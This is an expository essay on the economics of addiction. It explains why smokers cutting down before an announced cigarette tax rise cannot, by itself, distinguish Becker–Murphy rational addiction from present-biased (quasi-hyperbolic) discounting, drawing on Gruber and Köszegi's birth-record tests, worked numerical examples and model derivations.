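# Forward-looking demand for addictive goods, and why it cannot tell rational addiction from present bias

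## Habit, discounting and self-control: the concepts needed

Rational addiction is the economic theory that people smoke, drink or gamble as part of a plan. They foresee the harm the habit will do them later and go ahead because they judge it worthwhile anyway. Much of the evidence comes from cigarette taxes. At the end of May 1997, for example, Alaska passed a 70-cent cigarette tax increase that would start in October. Prices rose only 4 cents in the third quarter, then 88 cents in the fourth, so for about four months Alaskan smokers could know that cigarettes would soon be much more expensive while still paying almost the old price. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi pooled tax increases from across the United States and found that new mothers smoked less once a state had passed an increase, before anyone had to pay it.

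People who cut down before a tax starts seem to give the future some weight, or they would have waited. Many economists took such responses as support for rational addiction. But a smoker can cut down because she cares about the future and still smoke more than she would want if asked in advance. Telling her apart from a smoker who keeps to a plan is harder than it looks, and explaining exactly why requires a few concepts.

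### The habit stock

With most goods, last month's consumption makes little difference to how much a person wants this month. With cigarettes it makes a great deal. Economists represent the accumulated past by a single number, the habit stock S, which consumption builds up and time wears down. Gruber and Köszegi write it as

S(t+1) = (1 − d)(S(t) + a(t))

where a(t) is consumption in period t and d is the share of the stock that disappears each period. Take d = 0.5 and someone who starts from nothing and smokes 10 packs a month. Her stock is 5 after one month, 7.5 after two, 8.75 after three, and it creeps up towards 10. If she stops, it halves every month.

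A larger stock makes a smoker worse off at any given level of smoking, which is tolerance in the economists' broad sense (it covers damaged health as well as dulled pleasure). It also makes her want to smoke more, which is reinforcement. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) shows both effects in a simple model. The smoker's utility, a number for how good a period is for her while she lives through it, is x − ρS in a month when she smokes and y − (ρ + σ)S in a month when she abstains. Each unit of stock therefore lowers her utility by ρ whatever she does, and by a further σ if she abstains. The immediate gain from smoking is the difference between the two expressions, x − y + σS. This gain grows with the stock even as both of her options get worse, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call the trap of addiction.

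A larger stock makes a smoker crave more, but a smoker who looks ahead may notice that it also makes each further cigarette more damaging, and hold back. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, consumption is a = λS + m, where S is the stock, λ is the net response of consumption to the stock, and m is a constant that depends on price. If λ is 0.3, one more unit of stock raises this month's smoking by 0.3. When λ is positive there is adjacent complementarity, meaning that consumption in one period raises the desire to consume in the periods next to it.

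Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, made this the definition of addiction: a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. They also worked out when that happens. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

(r + 2d) × C > H

Here C is the extra craving that a unit of stock produces, H is the speed at which the marginal harm of the stock grows, r is the rate at which she discounts the future, and d is again the rate at which the stock decays. So a good becomes addictive more easily for impatient people than for patient ones, and a habit whose effects fade fast is more addictive, other things equal, than one whose effects linger. The same good can satisfy the condition for some people but not others. Becker and Murphy list liquor, cigarettes and gambling as addictive to some people, along with jogging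 and religion, where the stock brings later benefits.

A person can meet the condition without making a mistake. Even a perfectly patient person, with r = 0, can meet it if the craving term is large enough. Becker and Murphy's addict compares the pleasure of a cigarette with its full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the later harm. If a pack costs 5 dollars and does 6 dollars' worth of future damage, its full price is 11 dollars, and someone who values it at 12 buys it knowing this. Critics had objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that misery, from a divorce or a death, for example, often starts the addiction, and that these people would be even unhappier without the drug. Smoking that increases year after year is also poor evidence, by itself, of lost self-control, because in this model a person with a strong enough addiction plans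 to consume more over time and fully anticipates the increase.

### Two ways to discount the future

All of this leaves open how a person weighs later against now. The standard assumption in economics is exponential discounting, in which every additional period of delay shrinks the weight on utility by the same factor δ:

U(t) = u(t) + δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who chooses the best plan by her current preferences generally won't follow it if she is free to reconsider later, even if everything turns out as she expected. When the weight on a future date depends only on how far off it is, the one exception is discounting at a constant rate, called exponential discounting. An exponential discounter weighs 1958 against 1957 the same way in 1957 as she did in 1956, so she keeps to her plan.

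The usual alternative changes one thing. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting puts an additional factor β, below 1, on everything that isn't happening now:

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. They drop sharply between now and the next period, then decline exponentially. With β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about its descendants. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to conflicts within one person, drawing on psychologists' findings that animals and people discount short delays much more steeply than long ones. This pattern is commonly called present bias.

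Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and let a period be one month. Smoking in April gives a smoker a pleasure worth 8 that month and a harm worth 10 in May. In March, both are in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.7, values smoking in April at 0.7 × 8 − 0.7 × 10 = −1.4, and wants not to smoke. When April comes, the pleasure is immediate and only the harm is discounted, so she values smoking at 8 − 0.7 × 10 = +1 and smokes, although she has learned nothing new. Her March ranking expresses her long-run preferences, the ones she holds when every option is still in the future.

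A smoker who discounts exponentially can be just as impatient without ever reversing her preference. If she has β = 1 and δ = 0.7, she values smoking today at 8 − 7 = +1. A month ahead, she values it at 0.7 × 8 − 0.49 × 10 = +0.7. The second figure is 0.7 times the first, so it must have the same sign.

A β of 0.7 is reasonable. Gruber and Köszegi looked at experiments in which people discounted small rewards by 10 to 30 percent a week, and concluded that β is at least 0.7 over such horizons. Attributing that much impatience to δ instead would be absurd, since 0.7 a month compounds to about 0.014 over a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, make the same point with a much smaller number. An exponential discounter who cares just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow would value a year from now at 0.026 of today, and nobody discounts the future that heavily. They conclude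 that any noticeable impatience over short delays is evidence of present bias. The argument is good, but applying it requires a measure of the impatience itself. An observer who sees only that someone lit a cigarette can't tell whether she discounted a large harm heavily or expected a small one.

### Looking ahead without keeping to the plan

Becker and Murphy define rationality as "a consistent plan to maximize utility over time". This requires the addict to be both forward-looking and time-consistent. She is forward-looking if she gives some weight to the future effects of what she does now, and time-consistent if her ranking of two future courses of action stays the same unless she learns something new. They proposed anticipated price rises as a test, which made sense because the rival they had in mind was the myopic consumer, who gives the future no weight. Gruber and Köszegi object that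 "forward-looking behavior does not imply time consistency".

The smoker with β = 0.7 shows why. If next month's harm rises from 10 to 12, today's sum becomes 8 − 8.4 = −0.4, so she abstains. She abstains because the future harm is greater, even though she is the same smoker who broke her March resolution.

Present bias and inconsistency are also separate. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe present bias as a pattern in a person's preferences at a single date, in which she prefers 1 now to 2 next period but prefers 2 in two periods' time to 1 next period. Inconsistency arises if, when next period arrives, she treats it as the new "now" and applies the same drop in weight to the periods after it. The models of addiction discussed here assume that she does.

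A model of present bias must also specify what the consumer believes about her future bias. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin systematically compared two extreme assumptions that Strotz and Pollak had laid out. A naive consumer expects to be time-consistent from the next period on, while a sophisticated one foresees that the bias will return. They have identical preferences and differ only in their predictions about themselves. The comparison below adds the myopic and exponential consumers and uses the cigarette worth 8 now and −10 next month. It sets δ = 1 and, for the naive and sophisticated consumers, β = 0.7.

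| Agent | Weight on utility i periods ahead | Verdict on the cigarette today | What she expects of herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | +8, smokes | Nothing that affects her choice |
| Exponential | δ^i | −2, abstains | To carry out her plan, and she does |
| Naive | βδ^i | +1, smokes | To behave like the exponential agent from next month; she is wrong |
| Sophisticated | βδ^i | +1, smokes | To be present-biased next month as well; she is right |

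The last column seems to make no difference in this example, because the harm arrives whatever she does next month. With an addictive good it usually does matter. If today's cigarette adds one unit to next month's stock and then wears off, that unit lowers her utility next month by ρ + σ if she abstains, but only by ρ if she smokes, since she escapes the additional pain of abstaining. A naive smoker who is sure she's about to quit therefore expects a larger loss from today's cigarette than a sophisticated one who knows she will carry on, and may smoke less because of her mistake. But sophistication can also reduce smoking. A sophisticated smoker may abstain today so that next month's craving is weak enough to resist, or pay for a commitment device that puts cigarettes out of reach, which a naive smoker sees no need for. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's analysis of addiction, either effect can be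 the larger one, depending on how addicted she already is and how strong the temptation is.

### What unlimited data could settle

A person who cuts down before a tax takes effect could be any of these four consumers except the myopic one, who doesn't respond to a price she doesn't yet pay. Choosing among the other three raises a problem that economists call identification. Manski, in *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life* (2003), explains it with the example of someone watching a person and the person's reflection move at almost the same instant. The observer can't tell from the movements alone whether the image makes the person move, the person makes the image move, or something else moves both. Watching a thousand more times won't help. The observer needs an assumption from outside the observations, in this case some knowledge of optics.

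A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value under stated assumptions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949 to separate this question from the statistical one of how far to trust a small sample. As Manski (1992) put it in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, a bigger sample sharpens the inferences researchers already make but doesn't let them make new kinds.

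Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* entry *identification*, define observational equivalence for structures, which are models with a number filled in for every parameter. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A single parameter is identified if every structure observationally equivalent to the true one gives it the same value, so β might be identified even where other parts of a model are not.

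Suppose one smoker has β = 0.7 and expects a harm of 10, while another has β = 1 and expects a harm of 7, perhaps because she has a stronger constitution. Both have δ = 1, so each weighs a benefit of 8 against a discounted harm of 7 and smokes. If smoking became a fifth more harmful to each, the discounted harm would rise to 8.4 and both would stop. An observer who sees only these choices, and not the harms, cannot tell whether β is 0.7 or 1, however many such pairs she watches.

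Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, so simplicity is a weak reason to settle on β = 1. Looking for another kind of data is more promising. If both women had to make a binding decision a month in advance, the first would turn the cigarette down at −1.4 and the second would still accept it at +1. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly advise that estimating β and δ requires some choices that trade the present against the future and others that trade one future date against a later one.

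## What it shows when smokers cut down before a price rise

The case for rational addiction from early cutting down is a short argument:

1. If smokers are rational addicts, they will smoke less once they learn that cigarettes are about to become more expensive.
2. If smokers are myopic, they will carry on as before until the price actually changes.
3. Smokers do smoke less in advance.
4. Therefore smokers are probably rational addicts.

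Rational addicts cut down early because of the habit stock. Suppose a tax due in October will make a smoker quit. Each cigarette she smokes in September adds to the craving she will have to endure in October, so September's cigarettes become less worth smoking as soon as she hears about the tax, even though their price hasn't changed. A smoker who expects only to cut down in October has the same reason to smoke less in September, but a weaker one.

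The prediction has an exception. *Testing Rational Addiction* (Dragone and Raggi, 2018) shows that when a good is only weakly addictive, a rational addict who expects a temporary price rise consumes more beforehand. Cigarettes are probably addictive enough, and cigarette taxes permanent enough, for the usual prediction to hold. With milder goods, an increase in advance wouldn't refute rational addiction.

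We can infer rational addiction from smokers cutting down before a price rise only if every smoker must be either a rational addict or myopic. A present-biased smoker is neither, and may also cut down early.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an economist considers only rational addiction and myopia, and thinks rational addiction is twice as likely. She expects an early drop in smoking with probability 0.9 if smokers are rational addicts and 0.1 if they are myopic. When she sees the drop, her confidence in rational addiction rises from 67 to 95 percent. Now suppose she starts with 40 percent on rational addiction, 40 on present bias and 20 on myopia, and expects the drop with probability 0.9 under present bias too. After seeing it, she has 49 percent on rational addiction, 49 on present bias and 3 on myopia (with rounding). The drop makes myopia much less likely, but it gives her no reason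 to favor rational addiction over present bias.

Ruling out myopia was still worth doing, because most economic models of addiction left out the future until the mid-1980s. But researchers first had to show that people respond to future prices, and even that was difficult.

### Testing with next year's prices

Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy published the most influential early test in 1994, using annual cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, write out the equation that researchers usually estimate in such tests:

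C(t) = θ₀ + θC(t−1) + θδC(t+1) + θ₁P(t)

Here C(t) is consumption in year t, P(t) is the price, θ measures how strongly last year's consumption affects this year's, and δ is the yearly discount factor. The equation assumes that the habit stock wears off completely within a year. If smokers are myopic, the coefficient on next year's consumption should be zero.

Next year's consumption can't go directly into the equation, because a health scare that reduces smoking this year will probably reduce it next year too, even if nobody looks ahead. Becker, Grossman and Murphy therefore used next year's price to predict next year's consumption, and put the prediction into the equation. In effect, they tested whether people smoke less this year when prices are going to rise next year. They found that people do, and later researchers mostly found the same for cigarettes and other substances.

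In a 2000 working paper, Gruber and Köszegi repeated the test with data up to 1997 and at first got much the same result. The coefficient on next year's consumption was about a third of the coefficient on last year's. In the equation, this ratio is δ, so the result implied that smokers value next year at only a third of this year, which is implausibly low. Gruber and Köszegi then checked whether smokers could have known about tax changes a year ahead. Of the 160 state cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures had enacted only 8 at least a year before they took effect. In most cases, a smoker who cut down because of next year's tax would have had to guess that legislators would pass it.

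The sales figures were also a problem because they record shipments from wholesalers to retailers, which can rise while smoking falls if people stock up before a price rise. Using annual data doesn't really solve this. People are unlikely to hoard cigarettes for a tax that is a year away, but they are also unlikely to know about it that early, and by the time they do, the tax is close enough for them to start hoarding.

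Gruber and Köszegi's most serious complaint was that the result might have nothing to do with anticipation. If taxes and prices rise in states where smoking is already declining, next year's price will be correlated with this year's smoking even if every smoker is myopic. This pattern is plausible because tobacco companies that are losing customers may charge the remaining ones more, and state governments that are losing revenue may raise cigarette taxes. In many other areas of economics, researchers who find that a future price appears to affect present behaviour conclude that their model is wrong.

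As a check, Gruber and Köszegi gave each state its own time trend, and separately looked at changes from one year to the next. The coefficient on next year's price fell below its standard error. When they used taxes instead of prices, the coefficient turned positive, as if people smoked more in the year before a tax increase. The standard errors became smaller and the effect of the current price largely persisted, so lost precision wasn't the cause. Even without either adjustment, the coefficient on next year's tax was positive over Becker, Grossman and Murphy's own period, 1955 to 1985.

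The standard equation can also find addiction where there is none. Dragone and Raggi report that Auld and Grootendorst applied it to milk and oranges in 2004, and the estimates implied that both were more addictive than cigarettes.

### Taxes that states had passed but not yet imposed

For their own test, Gruber and Köszegi used only tax increases that smokers could have known about before they had to pay them. They searched state legislative histories for the dates when each state enacted an increase and when it took effect. Of the increases from 1973 to 1996, 36 took effect in the month of enactment and 44 in the following month. Another 68 took effect after a gap of at least one full month, and the longest gap was seven months.

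They also needed monthly figures for each state on smoking rather than sales, which they found in birth records. From 1989, the national birth files recorded whether each mother smoked and how much, except in a few states. About 4 million births a year had this information, or roughly 5,300 in the typical state and month. Between 1989 and 1996, new mothers, including non-smokers, smoked an average of 1.92 cigarettes a day.

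The regression, with the symbols changed to avoid confusion with β and δ, was

smoking = a + b × effective tax + g × enacted tax + state effect + month effect + error

The effective tax is the one smokers currently pay, and the enacted tax is the one the legislature has passed. They differ only between enactment and implementation, when the enacted rate has risen but the effective rate hasn't, so g measures the response to the news alone. The state effects control for lasting differences between states, and the month effects control for nationwide changes. Gruber and Köszegi dropped the months of enactment and implementation, since either event could fall anywhere within the month. They also added the effective tax from two months earlier to allow for people who adjust slowly.

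They estimated g at −0.344, with a standard error of 0.142 and a 95 percent interval of about −0.62 to −0.07. Converted to an elasticity, this means that when a state announced a tax that would raise prices by 10 percent, new mothers smoked about 1.8 percent less before the tax took effect. The coefficient on the current tax was −0.215, and the coefficient on the tax two months earlier was −0.118. The three coefficients add up to the full effect of a tax that has been in force for a while, so about half of the eventual reduction happened before the tax took effect. That share is rough because neither of the two smaller coefficients is statistically different from zero.

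There were also fewer relevant episodes than the size of the dataset suggests. Between 1989 and 1996, only 28 tax increases took effect a full month or more after enactment. By Gruber and Köszegi's tabulation, those gaps total at most 56 of the 4,341 state-months in the regression. Millions of births make each monthly average precise but don't add to the number of tax increases.

The result survived the checks that had undone the older test. Adding a separate trend for each state reduced the estimate by about a fifth. In another version, Gruber and Köszegi took average smoking over the gap, subtracted smoking in the month before enactment, and compared this change with changes at times when the state had enacted nothing. The table gives the coefficient on the enacted tax from each version, with standard errors in brackets, next to the corresponding estimates from monthly sales data for 1982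 to 1996.

| Version of the test | New mothers' smoking, cigarettes per day | Sales, packs per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| State and month effects | −0.344 (0.142) | +2.307 (1.066) |
| With a trend for each state | −0.271 (0.117) | +2.195 (1.061) |
| Change since before enactment | −0.299 (0.130) | +2.486 (1.608) |

Cigarette sales rose between the announcement of a tax increase and its start, the same kind of period in which mothers smoked less. The obvious explanation is hoarding. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January. Sales that November were 6.68 packs per person, slightly below the previous year's figure, then jumped to 8.71 in December and fell back to around 6 for the next few months.

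Shops could have done some of the hoarding, but they usually had little to gain from it. Gruber and Köszegi found that in ten of the twelve largest recent tax changes, the new tax also applied to cigarettes that shops already had in stock.

Smokers who stock up before a price rise are looking ahead, but not necessarily to the effects of addiction. People also stock up on washing powder before its price rises, just to pay the old price. To find out whether smokers consider how today's cigarette will affect next month's craving, researchers need to measure how much people smoke, because hoarding can make sales rise even while smoking falls.

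The hoarding also suggests that sellers didn't raise prices as soon as they heard about the tax, since people wouldn't have rushed to stock up if the price had already gone up. An early increase would have meant that mothers were responding to an ordinary price rise. Gruber and Köszegi also looked at quarterly prices for a carton of Winston in selected cities and found no sizable early increases. Alaska's 4-cent rise before its 70-cent tax was typical. In Michigan, which passed a 50-cent tax increase at the end of 1993 to start the following May, prices rose by 5 cents up to the second quarter of 1994 and by 50 cents in the third.

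The possibility that the women kept smoking as before and only changed what they told the hospital is harder to dismiss. They may hear a lot about the harm of smoking during a tax debate, and a woman who has just given birth might be reluctant to admit that she smokes. Gruber and Köszegi tried two checks, which they call casual. They searched the main Boston newspapers for extra anti-smoking advertising in the gaps before two Massachusetts tax increases, in 1992 and 1996, and found none. Then they added a variable to the regression for whether a state had announced any tax increase. If publicity were behind the result, this variable should have accounted for much of the effect, since a small tax can generate publicity too. It was insignificant, and the coefficient on the size of the tax did not change.

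However, the standard error on that coefficient rose by about half. An increase of that size would put the standard error on the −0.299 estimate at roughly 0.195, and the estimate would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level. The check is mildly reassuring at best, and Gruber and Köszegi point out that it can't account for publicity that grows with the size of the tax.

It is also unclear which months the women had in mind. The question on the form is about smoking during pregnancy, but the test assumes that the answers describe the month of birth. Gruber and Köszegi compared the birth records, in which 16.2 percent of mothers smoked, with a national health survey, in which 20.6 percent of women had smoked at some point in their pregnancy and 16.6 percent had smoked throughout. The birth records are much closer to the second survey figure, which suggests that women who had quit before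 the birth mostly didn't report themselves as smokers. If some women did answer for the whole pregnancy, the test would understate how much they responded to a recent announcement.

New mothers are an unusual group of smokers. They smoked about 12 cigarettes a day, against nearly 19 for all adult smokers, and they had an especially good reason to think about the future, which could make them more forward-looking than other smokers. But a woman who still smokes when her baby is born has already resisted one of the strongest reasons to quit. These mothers did respond less to current taxes than the sales data would suggest, with a price elasticity of −0.35 compared with −0.8. The bias could go either way, so the figure of 1.8 percent should not be applied to smokers in general.

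It is reasonable to reject the view that all smokers are purely myopic, though Gruber and Köszegi put it a little strongly when they conclude that their evidence "clearly" rules out myopic models. They studied 28 tax increases, and their estimate is about two and a half standard errors from zero. But three versions of the test support the same conclusion, the simplest alternative explanations fit the evidence poorly, and people who stock up before a tax increase presumably give some thought to the future.

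The regression gives an average, so a minority of women could have produced the whole response while the rest ignored the news. It also doesn't show why women cut down. A woman with a limited supply of cheap packs might smoke less to make them last, which requires her to think ahead about money but not about how smoking now will affect her later cravings.

### Later studies of cigarettes, beer and phones

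Specialists know about this gap in the argument. Piccoli and Tiezzi say that one of the main empirical problems with rational addiction theory is that its demand equation looks the same as the one for forward-looking people with inconsistent preferences. Researchers have nevertheless continued to test rational addiction mainly against myopia.

Dragone and Raggi studied American smoking from 1970 to 2016 using an improved version of the standard equation, and concluded that smoking behavior was compatible with rational addiction. They compared their model with one in which cigarettes aren't addictive, one in which smokers are myopic, and the older equation for rational addicts. None of these describes a smoker who looks ahead and then breaks her plan. Their own model assumes exponential discounting, which implies that smokers stick to their plans, so a good fit to the data is evidence that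 they do only if a model of smokers who break their plans fits worse.

In *Addiction and Alcohol Tax*, a preliminary draft on Japanese alcohol taxes, Hayashida, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) tracked household purchases of beer and similar drinks between 2014 and 2021. They regressed each household's monthly alcohol consumption, inferred from its purchases, on the previous month's consumption, the current price and the next month's price. Both past consumption and the future price mattered, so they described consumers as "rationally addicted to alcohol products". Emily Wang, in *Japanese Beer Tax*, her discussion slides on the study, likewise listed dependence on past consumption and on the future price under the heading of rational addiction.

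But the coefficient on the next month's price was +1.31, with a standard error of 0.506, so people bought more alcohol when its price was about to rise, rather than cutting down early. Hayashida and colleagues then ran a version of Gruber and Köszegi's test on "third beer", a cheap malt-free drink whose tax rose from 28 to 37.8 yen per 350 ml can in October 2020. The coefficient on the enacted tax was +11.7, with a standard error of 1.34. It was about twice as large for households with a car as for those without, which would make sense if people were using their cars to stock up.

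Hayashida and colleagues are surely right to read this as stockpiling. They had said in advance that the coefficient could be positive or negative, because forward-looking consumers might stock up or might start drinking less. This is a fair test of whether people look ahead, but a very weak test of rational addiction, since either a rise or a fall would support it and only no response would count against it.

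The same study then fits a detailed model of buying and drinking, and estimates β at about 0.80 and δ at about 0.98. If those estimates are right, the consumers it calls rationally addicted are present-biased, which Becker and Murphy's definition of rational addiction rules out. The study evidently uses "rationally addicted" to mean only that people have a habit and pay attention to future prices.

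Chumacero (2026) was more careful. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, he estimated a rational-addiction model on monthly sales of legal cigarettes in Bolivia from 2015 to 2025, but declined to use it for policy because his data left the results too imprecise. He also warned against treating legal sales as total smoking, since smokers may switch to untaxed cigarettes when taxes go up. The cigarette company CITSA funded the study, whose sceptical conclusions about tobacco taxes suit the industry, but the warning about legal sales is correct.

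The cleanest recent evidence of anticipation comes from three randomised trials on mobile phone use, reported in *Leveraging Rational Addiction Theory to Reduce Mobile Usage* (Somasundaram, Zimmermann and Pham, 2025). Some participants learned in advance that they would later have targets for reducing their phone use, with incentives attached, and they started cutting down before the targets applied. Random assignment avoids the problem with trends that affected the cigarette studies, the researchers measured phone use objectively, and people cannot stockpile screen time. The effect appeared when people had a fixed daily target, but not when their reward was proportional to how much they cut down. It was stronger among heavy users and among people who were more confident of meeting their targets.

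Somasundaram and colleagues describe the early reductions as "consistent with rational addiction". They argue that participants were unlikely to have cut down merely because the announcement gave them a goal or because they wanted to see whether they could. This makes forward-looking habit formation a more convincing explanation, but present-biased people can also form habits and look ahead.

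## Why a present-biased smoker also cuts down early

A smoker who is deciding how much to smoke this month has three things to weigh at the last pack: how much she will enjoy it, what it costs in the shop, and what it adds to the stock she carries into next month. If she has chosen the amount she most wants, these balance:

marginal pleasure − price + βδ(1 − d) × (marginal value of next month's stock) = 0

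This is the first-order condition in Gruber and Köszegi's model, which adds present bias to Becker and Murphy's theory. The marginal value of the stock is negative for a harmful habit, because more stock makes later months worse. A share 1 − d of what she adds to the stock today survives into next month, which she weights by βδ. An exponential smoker has the same condition with β = 1.

Suppose a unit of next month's stock does 20 dollars of harm, including all its later effects. Half the stock wears off each month, δ is 1, and a pack costs 5 dollars. An exponential smoker counts 10 dollars of future harm against each pack, so she smokes until the last pack is worth 15 dollars to her. A present-biased smoker with β = 0.7 counts only 7 dollars of harm, so she smokes until the last pack is worth 12 dollars to her.

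Suppose a state announces a tax, and the news raises the harm from a unit of stock to 22 dollars. The exponential smoker now stops at the pack worth 16 dollars and the present-biased smoker at the pack worth 12.70. Both smoke less before they have paid any of the tax. Present bias weakens her response to the news, but she would ignore the news entirely only if β were zero, which would make her myopic.

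### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

News of an October tax increases the harm from a present-biased smoker's stock of past smoking, just as it does for a rational addict. If she expects to smoke less from October, the craving she builds up by smoking in September will be harder to live with. Gruber and Köszegi call this the "make quitting easier" effect.

The tax also gives her a reason to smoke more in September. With d = 0.5, she can undo the extra stock from one more September pack by smoking half a pack less in October, which leaves her November stock where it would have been. If October's cigarettes cost a dollar more, that half pack saves her another 50 cents. It pays to move some smoking into the cheap month. (This isn't hoarding, since she really does smoke the extra pack in September.)

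For an exponential smoker, the sign of λ determines which effect is larger. Suppose λ = 0.4, d = 0.5 and δ = 1, and a price rise in October alone would make her smoke 10 fewer cigarettes that month at any given stock. When she hears about it in September, the chance to shift her smoking adds 5 cigarettes and the wish for a weaker habit removes 7, so she smokes 2 fewer. In general, for each cigarette she would cut in October, shifting adds δ(1 − d) cigarettes in September and the habit effect removes δ(1 − d)(1 + λ), for a net cut of δ(1 − d)λ. She therefore smokes less in September if λ is positive, more if it is negative, and the same amount if it is zero.

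If the October price rise were permanent, the same smoker would cut her September smoking by nearly 7 cigarettes instead of 2. The habit effect would be stronger because she would expect to smoke less in every month after October too.

### What each smoker expects to do next month

Present-biased smokers require more careful analysis, because the harm from next month's stock depends on how much they will smoke from then on, or on how much they think they will.

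The swap between September and October gives the exponential smoker's condition directly. Let N(t) be the net enjoyment of the last pack in month t, which is its marginal pleasure minus its price, and let L(t) be the loss she suffers in month t from one more unit of stock. If she smokes one more pack this month and 1 − d packs fewer next month, she gains N(t) now. Next month she gives up (1 − d)N(t+1) of enjoyment and suffers (1 − d)L(t+1) from the extra stock. After that, everything is as it would have been. If her plan is the best one available, a small swap like this can't improve it, so the gain must equal the discounted loss:

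Exponential: N(t) = δ(1 − d) × [N(t+1) + L(t+1)]

Economists call such a condition, which links the best choice in one period to the best choice in the next, an Euler equation. The naive smoker's version looks almost the same:

Naive: N(t) = βδ(1 − d) × [N\*(t+1) + L\*(t+1)]

The β reflects the extra discount she applies to next month because it is in the future. The stars, which matter more, mark values at the amount she *plans* to smoke next month. An exponential smoker with her stock would smoke that amount, but she will smoke more. So a naive smoker may cut down in September to make quitting in October easier, and then not quit. Her September cut was still a real response to her plan for October. This is a problem for a researcher, who can record how much she smoked in October but not how much she had planned to smoke.

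A sophisticated smoker can't count on making the swap at all. She knows that in October she will smoke whatever she wants in October. The best she can do is choose the amount that suits her now, given how her later choices will respond to the stock she leaves. Gruber and Köszegi treat this as a game between the same person at different dates and look for an equilibrium, which is a rule for smoking that she has no wish to break in any month if she expects to follow it afterwards. Her condition is

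Sophisticated: N(t) = δ(1 − d) × {[1 + (1 − β)λ] × N(t+1) + βL(t+1)}

Here βL(t+1) is next month's loss from the stock, shrunk by present bias. The plain N(t+1) stands for the harm in all the months after that. It has no β in front because next month she will choose her smoking so that N(t+1) equals β times that later harm. The new term is (1 − β)λN(t+1). Each unit of stock she carries forward makes her smoke λ more next month. She will think this extra smoking worthwhile then, but today she thinks it a mistake, and (1 − β)N(t+1) is the net loss she sees today from each extra pack. If β is 1, the term disappears and she is an exponential smoker.

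A present-biased smoker who knows about her bias can smoke more than a naive one, because she expects to give in later anyway, or less, because a weaker craving will be easier to resist, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. In their working paper, Gruber and Köszegi call these the pessimism and incentive effects, and add another reason for restraint, which they call damage control. Even if her stock of past smoking didn't affect how much she smoked next month, it would affect how much she *should* smoke, and a smaller stock would bring the two closer.

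Their example is a person who should write a paper tomorrow but knows she will want to play basketball instead. She can make sure she has nobody to play with (the incentive effect), practise her jump shot so that she at least enjoys the game (the pessimism effect), or start the paper today to limit the damage.

A sophisticated present-biased smoker can still react to a tax in advance. Her present bias changes how she expects the tax to affect her later smoking, and therefore how strongly she reacts.

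### How much each smoker cuts down

To get actual sizes, Gruber and Köszegi follow Becker and Murphy in assuming that utility is quadratic. In slightly changed notation, with every letter standing for a positive number, a month with smoking a and stock S gives her

v(a, S) = ba − hS − ½Fa² + CaS − ½HS²

The first cigarette gives pleasure b, and F measures how quickly the pleasure fades as the smoker smokes more. The first unit of stock does harm h, and H measures how quickly the harm grows. Each unit of stock also raises the pleasure of smoking by C, the craving. She spends the rest of her income on other things, and each dollar spent on them is always worth the same to her.

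With this utility, all three kinds of smoker follow a straight-line rule, a = λS + μ, at least when they are far from the end of their lives. Prices affect only the constant, μ, so an announced tax changes consumption by the same number of cigarettes for light and heavy smokers who have the same tastes and discounting.

A sophisticated smoker's λ is positive when

C > βδ(1 − d)² / [1 − δ(1 − d)²] × H

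and an exponential smoker's when the same holds with β = 1. This is Becker and Murphy's condition for addiction in monthly steps, with β added. Since β multiplies the harm, present bias makes a good addictive to people who would otherwise have been safe from it.

The working paper then gives the response to a permanent price rise that starts now, next month or in two months. To shorten the formulas, let q be δ(1 − d), and let R be the cut a smoker would make if the price rose this month only, which is the price rise multiplied by (1 + λ)/(C + F), using her own λ. For the exponential smoker, let λ\* be her λ and K\* be q(1 + λ\*). For the sophisticated smoker, let B be 1 + (1 − β)λ and K be q(1 + λ)(βC + BF)/(C + F). The entries are reductions in this month's smoking.

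| Smoker | Price rises now | Price rises next month | Price rises in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | R(1 − q)/(1 − K\*) | Rqλ\*/(1 − K\*) | K\* × the cut for next month |
| Naive | R + Rβqλ\*/(1 − K\*) | Rβqλ\*/(1 − K\*) | K\* × the cut for next month |
| Sophisticated | R(1 − qB)/(1 − K) | R(K − qB)/(1 − K) | K × the cut for next month |

Suppose F = 1, C = 0.6, H = 0.6, d = 0.5 and δ = 1, with β = 0.7 for both present-biased smokers. These values are invented, so only the comparisons matter. They make λ about 0.41 for the exponential smoker and 0.46 for the other two. Suppose also that an immediate price rise would make the exponential smoker cut 10 cigarettes.

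| Smoker | Price rises now | Price rises next month | Price rises in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Naive | 9.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Sophisticated | 9.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The exponential, naive and sophisticated smokers all cut down before the price changes, and they cut down less the further away the change is. The naive and sophisticated smokers cut down early by almost the same amount, which fits Gruber and Köszegi's decision to discuss only the sophisticated smoker in the published article. Both of these present-biased smokers respond about a quarter less in advance than the exponential smoker.

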